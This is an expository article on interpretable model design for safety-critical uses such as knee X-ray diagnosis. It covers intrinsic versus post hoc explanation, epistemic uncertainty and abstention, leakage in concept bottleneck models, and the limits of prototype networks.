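# Intrinsic and Post Hoc Interpretability and Epistemic Uncertainty in Model Design

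## Two design choices and why safety engineers link them

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the parameters, which training sets using past data. Under this description, Newton's law of gravity, with its single constant, and a neural network with a billion parameters are the same sort of object and differ only in size and form. Size still affects how easily people can check a model. A physicist can see from Newton's formula how a larger gravitational constant would change an orbit, but nobody can tell what changing a network's parameters would do by reading through a billion of them.

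Interpretability researchers study how people can understand such a function, beyond counting how often it is right. Uncertainty researchers study how far to trust each output. Both problems lead to practical design choices. Suppose a hospital wants a model that takes a knee X-ray and outputs the probability that the patient has osteoarthritis, a wearing-down of the joint. The designer can build it from parts that a radiologist can read and test, or can train an opaque network and explain it afterwards. The designer must also decide whether the model outputs only a probability or also some measure of the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

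In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained standard image networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoid refried beans or beer, which ought to be impossible. The networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Dartmouth Health, whose researchers led the study, attributes the result to subtle, unintended patterns in the data. A network trained to find osteoarthritis could rely on the same patterns, and testing it on images from the same source would not reveal the problem.

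### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two approaches with a causal test. A model is intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the path that computes the output, so that changing them changes the output. For example, a concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays might estimate the width of the joint space and the size of any bone spurs, then compute its probability from those two numbers alone. A radiologist who thinks the width estimate is wrong can enter another value, and the probability changes. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. A typical example is a heat map marking the regions of the X-ray that mattered, and changing the map would not change the prediction.

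The test is weaker than it may seem. Every weight in an opaque network also lies on the computation path, so the result depends heavily on what counts as "readable", which is a judgement about what people can understand. Passing the test also does not show how much of the answer runs through the readable part. Some hybrid designs maintain accuracy by passing a second, unnamed stream of information alongside the readable components. Gao and colleagues still class these designs as intrinsic, while granting that they give up some of the match between structure and behaviour. If the knee model had such a stream, correcting the joint-space width would still change the probability, but perhaps only slightly.

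Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights the words that supposedly drove a language model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and so do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers. A radiologist's approval of a heat map is similarly weak evidence of faithfulness. *Mask of Truth*, a study of image networks in medicine, raises this concern about photographs of the eye, where an explanation can point to the correct region while the network uses the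 wrong feature inside it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even intrinsic designs must be verified before they are called "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, a weighting mechanism in language models that some researchers considered interpretable by design until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness. They also think it is unhelpful to judge faithfulness as yes or no. An explanation that simplifies a complicated function will be wrong on some input, so it is more useful to establish whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

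*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) examines what makes a component readable and distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Transparency can hold at several levels. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether someone can prove that it converges to a unique solution.

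Lipton disputes the common view that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are readable. They have algorithmic transparency, but nobody can simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs, and heavily engineered inputs leave the weights without an intuitive meaning. A radiologist could not interpret a linear knee model that summed four thousand texture statistics, for example. Even the weight on a plainly named input can mislead, because it depends on which other inputs are included. The coefficient that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

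Lipton sees some value in post hoc explanation because it doesn't reduce a model's accuracy and is the only kind of interpretability that people offer for their own decisions. But he worries that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

### Why a probability does not reveal ignorance

Whether to add a statement of ignorance depends on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even with more training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more or better data could remove.

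*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses coins to show how easily a single probability hides the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose someone has tossed a coin so often that she knows it is fair. Her probability of heads is 1/2, and her uncertainty is all aleatoric. She then gets a second coin that nobody has ever tossed, and every chance of heads $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Averaging over these values again gives her a probability of $\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 1/2$, although she knows nothing about this coin. A thousand tosses would teach her a good deal about the second coin's chance of heads but nothing new about the fair coin's, which she already knows.

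The knee model can face both situations. One X-ray shows a borderline joint of a kind where half the patients turn out to have the disease. Another shows a metal implant, and the training set contained no implants. The model might output 0.5 for both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter if someone has to decide immediately. It matters when there are other options, such as refusing the case or collecting more information. To distinguish the two X-rays, the model needs a richer output, such as a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the probability itself. This distribution would be a spike at 1/2 for the fair coin and a flat line for the untossed coin.

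Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, so the boundary between it and epistemic uncertainty also shifts with the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when the model has one input feature and separate cleanly when it has two. In the knee case, an additional MRI scan might resolve the borderline joint. The extra input lowers aleatoric uncertainty but tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model takes more data to fit.

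A class probability is not a reliable measure of a model's knowledge, because a model can output 0.98 for an input far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common type built from linear steps and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

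1. A ReLU network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region its class scores are linear functions of the input (plus a constant).
2. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a larger and larger number $\alpha$. Since the regions are convex and finite in number, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
3. From there on, the gap between the top score and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
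4. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, depends only on those gaps. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 0.73 and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995.

Confidence therefore approaches 1 as the input moves away from all the training data. The theorem requires one mild condition, that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Dividing all the scores by a constant afterwards, a standard correction for overconfidence, does not help.

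Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to X-rays, but the experiments give some evidence about inputs of this kind. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its average top-class confidence was 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.83 on noise, for which it should have given each class a probability of 0.10. Extra training against adversarially altered noise reduced average confidence to 0.10 on noise and 0.26 on house numbers. Confidence was still 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar-looking photographs of other things.

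The CIFAR-100 figure is the troubling one for a hospital, because a knee X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner looks far more like the training data than noise does. The 2023 paper *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* offers a guarantee instead of extra noise training. It proves that adding one more class to the network prevents arbitrarily high confidence, but this guarantee also concerns inputs far from the training data.

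### Safety as less risk and less ignorance

Varshney brought readability and abstention under one definition of safety in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), then extended the work with Alemzadeh in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016). The second paper takes its definition from general engineering, where safety is the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. An outcome counts as harmful only if the harm to people exceeds some threshold, so a misfiled email does not qualify. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities of outcomes are known, and epistemic uncertainty applies when those probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

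Ordinary training deals only with risk. It picks the function with the smallest average loss on the training examples and relies on later cases resembling them. Varshney and Alemzadeh list ways this can fail. The examples may come from a different population than the patients. They may leave parts of the input space empty, and there the model's behaviour depends entirely on its built-in assumptions. A low average loss also doesn't ensure good results for a clinic that will use the model on only forty people. Varshney contrasts a web portal that ranks news stories, which has billions of data points and where mistakes do little harm, with medical diagnosis, where mistakes can do serious harm and nobody can be sure that the training data are representative.

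Engineers in older fields have four broad strategies for safety, and Varshney and Alemzadeh find a counterpart in machine learning for each.

- **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when the builder of an airship does without hydrogen. Readable models belong here, as do models restricted to inputs that actually cause the outcome. People who can read the knee model can find an input that carries the scanner's signature and delete it before any patient is involved.
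- **Safety reserves** are margins, like a beam that can bear more than its expected load. The counterpart is to train for the worst case over a range of possible conditions, by limiting how far the model's risk can exceed the best achievable risk in any of them.
- **Safe fail** means that a system remains safe when it fails, as an electrical circuit does when a fuse blows. The counterpart is abstention: the model gives no prediction and a person takes the case.
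- **Procedural safeguards** sit outside the system's core function. Audits, operator training and posted warnings are the usual ones, and for machine learning the two authors add careful interface design and open data.

The problem with class probabilities also affects abstention. The usual rule is to abstain near the decision boundary, where the classes are almost tied. Varshney and Alemzadeh object that this makes sense only where training data are dense. In a region without data, the model's assumptions determine where the boundary lies, so distance from it means very little. They advise sending every rare combination of features to a person. They cite an IBM project to predict which employees would resign, in which an employee in Australia had gone 17 years without promotion and had no counterpart in the data. Such cases went to manual inspection. This takes time, so it is feasible in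 radiology but not in a system that must act within milliseconds.

Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count post hoc explanation as inherently safe design, because "the interpretation is not the decision rule" that makes the predictions. An engineer who studies a heat map is studying a different object from the one that will run in the clinic, and differences between the two can hide a hazard. This argument seems right and follows almost directly from what post hoc means, but Varshney and Alemzadeh do not compare the harm done by readable models with the harm done by opaque models that someone has explained and repaired. The closest evidence is the IBM project, where the team insisted on readable decision rules. By reading them, the team found that some predictive features reflected contracts that bound the staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period, a pattern that would not last.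 Nobody checked whether a post hoc method would have caught this flaw too. The argument also still allows engineers to use post hoc explanations in an audit, as a procedural safeguard.

The two design choices also address different kinds of ignorance. Engineers cannot foresee how an opaque network will react to a new scanner, and a readable design reduces that ignorance. Abstention addresses the model's lack of data about the knee it is assessing. A readable model could show every step of its calculation and still output 0.97 for an implant unlike anything in its training set.

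Gambhir and colleagues claim that interpretability reduces every type of model uncertainty. They too argue from examples, such as a physicist who can see from the form of Newton's law of gravitation that it becomes unreliable as the distance approaches zero. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a reason for caution with the example of a learner that must enclose the positive cases in a rectangle. If only upright rectangles are allowed, all those that fit the data classify some new points the same way. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, those that fit the same data no longer agree on these points. Readable models are often restricted in this way, which makes them falsely certain when the true shape is tilted.

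## Models that predict named concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the concept bottleneck model its usual form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Researchers had built similar systems for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon outperformed them, and named concepts got a reputation for reducing accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested whether named concepts still reduced accuracy in newer networks.

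### From image to concepts to answer

The model consists of two functions. The concept predictor $g$ takes an image $x$ and outputs one number per concept, $\hat c = g(x)$. The label predictor $f$ takes only those numbers and outputs the answer, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. A designer can build such a model from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to predict its concept. The training set therefore needs concept labels as well as answers. For each X-ray, for example, someone has to record whether there are bone spurs and how far the joint space has narrowed. After training, the model takes only the image as input.

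Training uses two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ measures how far the predicted concepts are from the recorded ones, and the label loss $L_Y$ does the same for the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the answer from the true concepts. In use, $f$ receives $g$'s imperfect predictions instead.
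- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to $g$'s predictions, so that $f$ can adjust to $g$'s usual mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising $L_Y + \lambda L_C$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on getting the concepts right. At $\lambda = 0$ the concept labels have no effect and the result is an ordinary network.

They tried all three on two data sets. One held 36,369 knee X-rays, which radiologists had graded for ten separate findings and for the overall severity of osteoarthritis, from 0 to 3. The other, CUB, held 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In the table, knee errors are root mean square errors and bird errors are percentages of wrong answers.

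| Training | Knee severity error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept errors are measured with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict each concept from the network's internal activity. On the knee data, the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, and the sequential model matched its accuracy with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird data, the ordinary network was more accurate than the joint model by 2.4 percentage points and the sequential model by almost 7.

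The concepts also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of scenery in training, and then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so it appears against many backgrounds and is less strongly linked to any one of them. Koh and colleagues point out that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily help.

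### Testing and correcting one concept at a time

Because each concept has its own labels, developers can measure the model's error rate on each one. A hospital could find that its model detects bone spurs reliably and calcification poorly, then label more X-rays that show calcification. With an ordinary network, the hospital would know only how often the final answer was wrong.

A person can also correct a concept while the model is in use, which is an intervention. Suppose the label predictor is linear and has three concepts, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes the score

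$$s = -3 + 2\,\hat c_{\text{narrowing}} + 3\,\hat c_{\text{spurs}} + 1\,\hat c_{\text{calcification}}$$

and converts it to a probability of osteoarthritis, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For one X-ray the concept predictor outputs 0.9 for narrowing, 0.8 for spurs and 0.2 for calcification. The score is $-3 + 1.8 + 2.4 + 0.2 = 1.4$ and the probability is 0.80. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image and sets its value to 0. The score falls by $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$ to $-1.0$, and the probability falls to 0.27. She can work out the effect of any correction in advance, by multiplying the concept's weight by the change in its value.

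Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten findings lowered the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate once all ten were correct, presumably because its label predictor had trained on true concepts. In the bird task, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The simulation involved no human experts and assumes that they never misjudge a concept, so it probably overestimates the gains.

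An intervention changes a value inside the model but does not show what causes the disease. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the swelling value could still improve the prediction, even though reducing the patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

### How a concept score can carry the answer

In one of the knee experiments, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a very small $\lambda$ and found that intervening on it, by replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones, slightly increased its error. The likely explanation is leakage. Most of these models use soft concepts, meaning that the label predictor receives a probability or a similar score instead of a yes or no, and that score can encode information beyond whether the concept is present.

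Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate this with a classifier for cats and dogs whose only concepts are fur and tail. Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts support nothing better than a guess. The concept predictor can still output slightly different probabilities for the two animals, as in these invented numbers:

| Animal | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail |
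|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 |

A label predictor with the score $200 \times (\text{fur} - \text{tail})$ then gives the cat a 98% probability of being a cat and the dog a 2% probability. Joint training favors this because, compared with outputting 0.91 every time, it raises the concept loss by about 0.0001 per image and lowers the label loss from 0.69 to 0.02. Anyone who checks the concepts will find them all correct. But if someone sees that the dog has fur and sets fur to 1, the difference becomes 0.08 and the score becomes 16, which makes the model almost certain that the dog is a cat.

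Two groups demonstrated leakage in 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reduced the knee model to one concept at a time. A single finding is a fairly weak guide to overall severity, and predictions from its true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. The jointly trained one-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a model with all ten concepts, so the single predicted value evidently carried information about severity unrelated to the concept it was named for. The separately trained models had errors close to those from the true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that only independent training might make the design work as intended.

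*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that soft concepts can leak information even when the concept predictor is trained without any knowledge of the task. The experiment used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so neither concept was present in any image. With the concept predictor frozen, a label predictor was trained to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept outputs. It reached 69% accuracy instead of the expected 50%. The predicted probability that an image is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. That distance varies with the digit's shape, so the probability still carries information about which digit it is.

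In a second experiment, three independent concepts determined the answer, but Mahinpei and colleagues named only two of them. Predictions from the true values of those two could reach an AUC of 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Its score for each named concept partly predicted the missing one.

### Why ordinary training imposes no bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit $Z_j$ for containing enough information to predict its concept $C_j$, which amounts to raising the mutual information $I(Z_j; C_j)$. Nothing in either loss penalises the unit for containing other information too. A real bottleneck would also require

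$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0,$$

meaning that for someone who already knows the concept, the unit reveals nothing more about the image $X$. A bone-spur score could satisfy the concept loss with its sign alone and encode the make of the scanner in its decimals. This seems to me the right diagnosis, since it also covers the digit experiment, where no pressure from the task shaped the concepts.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish leakage of the answer into a concept from leakage of one concept into another. They trace both to concept representations that can hold too much information, missing concepts, a label predictor of the wrong form, and too little weight on the concept labels. To illustrate missing concepts, they imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour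 grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and the model may learn to encode information about spread in the tumour-grade score. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that information too.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage on data sets with known facts about each image that the concepts did not cover. They trained one classifier to predict such a fact from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's concept units. Leakage is the second classifier's improvement over the first, as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the fact. The concept loss removed little or no leakage. On MPI3D, a set of images with known generating factors, an ordinary network scored 35.0% and a concept bottleneck model 28.1%. On CUB, both scored 3.8%.

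*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines a further problem with the bird benchmark. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up its noisy labels by majority vote, giving every bird of a species the same attributes. A photograph that hides the bird's legs therefore still has a label for leg colour. These species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual images in only about 82% of cases. A model that judged each image on its own evidence would therefore match the species-level labels about 82% of the time, but the models in the 2020 experiments reached 97%. They could do so only by recognising the species, or something close to it, and inferring what such birds usually look like.

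Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the true per-image attributes alone, and the best identified 37.5% of the birds. A jointly trained bottleneck model identified 58% when it learned from per-image labels and 73% when it learned from species-level labels. The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because a single crowd worker annotated each image and a model may pick up gradations that a yes-or-no label omits. To find where the extra accuracy came from, the researchers restricted the concept predictor to patches 33 pixels wide. The accuracy that a simple classifier could recover from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the extra information had come from a wider view of the bird and its surroundings. Adding joint training to the restricted model raised the recovered accuracy to 55% and cut concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Even with small patches, models trained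 on species-level labels often based their scores for body, wing and tail on the head, which is very distinctive of the species.

This criticism applies less to the knee results. Radiologists graded the findings for each X-ray separately. In the experiments by Margeloiu and colleagues, the ten true findings together nearly determined severity, predicting it with an error of only 0.16, so leakage could improve a model's predictions less.

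### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to use hard concepts, which pass the label predictor only 0 or 1. In the example above, cats and dogs would both become (1, 1) and accuracy would drop to 50%. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports this drop on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the answer: accuracy was high with soft values and close to 0.5 with hard ones. The price is that a spur with probability 0.51 now looks the same as one with probability 0.99. Havasi and colleagues soften this by drawing many sets of yes-or-no concepts at random, according to the predicted probabilities, and averaging the resulting answers. (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, instead give each concept an interval of probabilities.)

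Sampling each concept independently can produce impossible animals, such as one with both fur and scales. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, basing each prediction on the earlier ones. This captures correlations between concepts but makes prediction and intervention more complicated.

Whether hard concepts prevent leakage depends on how leakage is defined. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by definition, because the task label never influences concept training. But Saralajew and colleagues could identify 68% of the birds from thresholded concepts after training the model on species-level concept labels. Each species has its own combination of these labels, so a concept predictor that recognises the species can encode it in binary concepts.

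A residual channel, the unnamed stream in hybrid designs, can make up for missing concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) use one in a language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The channel weakens corrections, as Koh and colleagues had already noted, and it may also hold information that the named concepts already cover. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit for their missing third concept, the unit did not consistently learn that concept and sometimes contained information about the two named ones.

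Havasi and colleagues make the dependence on the channel measurable. Their completeness score is

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

the information about the answer $y$ in the named concepts $c$, divided by the information in the concepts and the image $x$ together. A score of 1 means that the named concepts suffice, and a low score means that important ones are missing. The user can also average out the channel and predict from the named concepts alone, at some cost in accuracy. This fits the position of *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), which accepts extra information about the answer if it is well controlled but holds that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

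Concept embedding models give each concept more room instead. For every concept they compute two vectors, $v^+$ for present and $v^-$ for absent, and a probability $p$. The label predictor receives the mixture

$$v = p\,v^+ + (1-p)\,v^-.$$

An intervention sets $p$ to 1 or 0 and so selects one of the two vectors. During training, the model sometimes receives the true value of $p$, which makes it respond better to corrections later. These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, but both vectors depend on the image and can hold a lot of information besides the concept. Because the answer depends on $v$, it can use information that the user cannot see in $p$.

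Saralajew and colleagues found that, with per-image labels, a concept embedding model identified 68% of the birds, while a classifier given only that model's concept probabilities identified 52%. When they blurred the body part a concept referred to, that concept's probability fell by 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A person watching the concept probabilities would have had little warning of those changes.

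The last remedy penalises the excess information directly. Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss, weighted by $\gamma$, that pulls each unit towards a fixed target of $+3$ if the concept is present and $-3$ if it is absent. Two images with the same spur label then have the same target, so the loss penalises any difference between their scores. The table shows leakage and task accuracy, as percentages, for several designs in their experiments. "Hard, in sequence" is the design of Havasi and colleagues that predicts hard concepts one after another.

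| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Soft bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 18.5 | 73.8 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2 | 100.0 | 27.2 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Hard, in sequence | 28.2 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 68.9 | 3.9 | 75.5 |
| Strongest penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 17.6 | 70.5 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

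The figures are starkest for MPI3D, where the concepts carry little information about the answer. The soft bottleneck's 99.9% was therefore almost entirely leakage, and accuracy collapses under either remedy that blocks it. The hard design still shows 28.2% because the measurement uses the units' values before thresholding, which retain extra information that the label predictor never receives.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by about three points and barely reduced leakage. Almudévar and colleagues concede that removing leakage completely remains difficult on varied data. The penalty did improve interventions. Correcting many concepts could increase the error of soft bottlenecks, whereas models with a low or medium penalty gained the most from corrections.

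### Concepts without hand labels

Concept labels are expensive, and many useful networks were trained without them. A designer can add a bottleneck to such a network after training. The designer freezes the network and, for each concept, finds a direction in its internal activity that separates images with the concept from images without it. An image's position along that direction is its concept score. A new label predictor, usually linear, replaces the old final layer and learns to compute the answer from the scores. The resulting model is intrinsically interpretable from the concept layer onwards, according to the causal test of Gao and colleagues.

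A retrofitted bottleneck can only use concepts that the finished network represents. The linear probes in the 2020 experiments got 9.3% of bird concepts wrong, compared with 3.4% or less for units trained on those concepts, so some loss is likely.

Finding each direction still takes labelled examples. A designer can avoid these by asking a language model for phrases that describe each class, such as "a curved beak", and using an image–text model to score how well each phrase matches an image. The image–text model maps images and phrases to vectors in the same space, and closer vectors get a higher score. The CIFAR-10 concepts in the leakage table came from a list of such phrases that Oikarinen and colleagues obtained from GPT-3 in 2023.

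Without hand labels, there is nothing to check an individual concept against. Jeon and colleagues, whose results Saralajew and colleagues report, tested label-free bottlenecks by deleting the part of the image that a concept described. The concept scores kept 87 to 90% of their value. A "curved beak" score that stays this high after the beak is deleted must depend mostly on something else.

High accuracy is no evidence for the phrases either, at least when there are many of them. Suppose the image–text model represents a picture by a vector $e$ of 512 numbers, and the score for each phrase is the dot product of $e$ with the phrase's own vector. With 512 phrases, the scores are $s = Te$, where the rows of the matrix $T$ are the phrase vectors. If no row is a combination of the others, $T$ has an inverse, and any linear classifier $w$ that works on the picture's vector can be rewritten for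 the scores:

$$w^\top e = (w^\top T^{-1})\, s.$$

A linear layer can compute exactly the same answers from 512 dictionary words as from 512 careful descriptions of birds, provided the words' vectors meet the same condition. Large sets of arbitrary words can therefore classify about as well as sensible ones. Mahinpei and colleagues found something similar with meaningless concepts, which they defined by randomly dividing the space of digit images. The soft scores for these concepts captured much of the data's structure and leaked more information as the number of concepts grew. Even a modest number of hard random concepts captured more than the researchers expected.

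A bottleneck with hundreds of named units and excellent accuracy may be readable only in the sense that each unit has a name. A large weight on "curved beak" explains a prediction only if the score tracks curved beaks, and the accuracy of the final answer cannot establish that. A designer can get some idea of whether accuracy depends on the phrases by swapping them for the same number of random words and retraining the last layer. If accuracy hardly changes, high accuracy is not a reason to trust the phrases. Checking whether a particular score matches its name still requires images that a person has labelled for that concept, though labelling a few hundred for testing would take far less work than labelling the whole training set.

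## Image models split into parts that can be tested separately

A prototype network uses example pictures instead of the named concepts in a concept bottleneck model, so it needs no concept labels. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, which trains on photographs labeled only by class. It compares patches of a new photograph with patches stored from the training photographs and picks the class whose stored patches match best. A radiologist using a version for knee X-rays would see patches of earlier X-rays beside the patient's own, each with a match score.

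### How ProtoPNet compares patches

Chen and colleagues tested the design mainly on CUB, the collection of 200 bird species. The calculation has four steps.

1. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, converts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector $z$ of a few hundred numbers, which stands for one patch of the photograph.
2. The model stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all. Each prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length as a cell.
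3. For each prototype, the model finds the closest of the 49 cells and turns the squared distance into a similarity score:

$$s_j = \max_z \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

4. The score for species $k$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j$, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities.

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.61, and an exact match gives 9.21. In one published example, a red-bellied woodpecker's head matched a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a stored wing with a score of 4.392. With weights of 1, these matches add 10.891 to the woodpecker score.

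Training has three stages. The first trains the network and the prototypes while holding the weights fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. Besides penalising wrong answers, the loss pulls some patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training photograph of the same species. This ties the prototype, until then only a point in the network's internal space, to a real patch of a photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it leaves confident correct predictions unchanged. The last stage refits the weights and drives those between prototypes and other species towards zero, so that the model relies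 less on reasoning of the form "not a sparrow, therefore a woodpecker".

Across six base networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below the ordinary version's to 2.9 points above it. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% on cropped photographs but tripled the number of prototypes to read.

The model uses the prototypes to compute its answer, since removing one changes the scores. But the network that produces the cell vectors is as opaque as any other, and the model compares the prototypes only with those vectors.

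### Closeness inside the network and likeness to the eye

Showing matched patches explains a prediction only if patches are close inside the network exactly when they look alike to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found patches that were close inside the network but looked different to people, and patches that looked alike but were far apart inside the network.

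They took bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and searched for faint noise that would move a match to a clearly wrong part of the image. No pixel value could change by more than 8 out of 255, which people do not notice. In one example, the noise moved a head prototype's match from the bird's head to its stomach, with a higher score than before, and the predicted species was still correct. On 200 photographs, they tried to move any one of the five strongest matches and succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one base network and 93.0% with another. Training on adversarially altered images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

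The other experiment is closer to ordinary practice, since few clinics will face noise designed to mislead them. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as could happen when images come from different sources. The models were 80 to 82% accurate on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45 to 50% accurate on the uncompressed originals. They had used compression marks to identify species, yet the displayed matches still showed parts of birds and gave no sign of this. A knee model could similarly rely on marks left by a particular scanner while displaying a convincing bone spur.

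Compressing randomly chosen training images, regardless of species, removed most of the gap. With one base network, accuracy was then 74.7% on the compressed test set and 76.3% on the originals. The similarity scores also became more stable, though not completely. Someone has to suspect compression before trying this remedy, and nothing in the prototypes suggested it.

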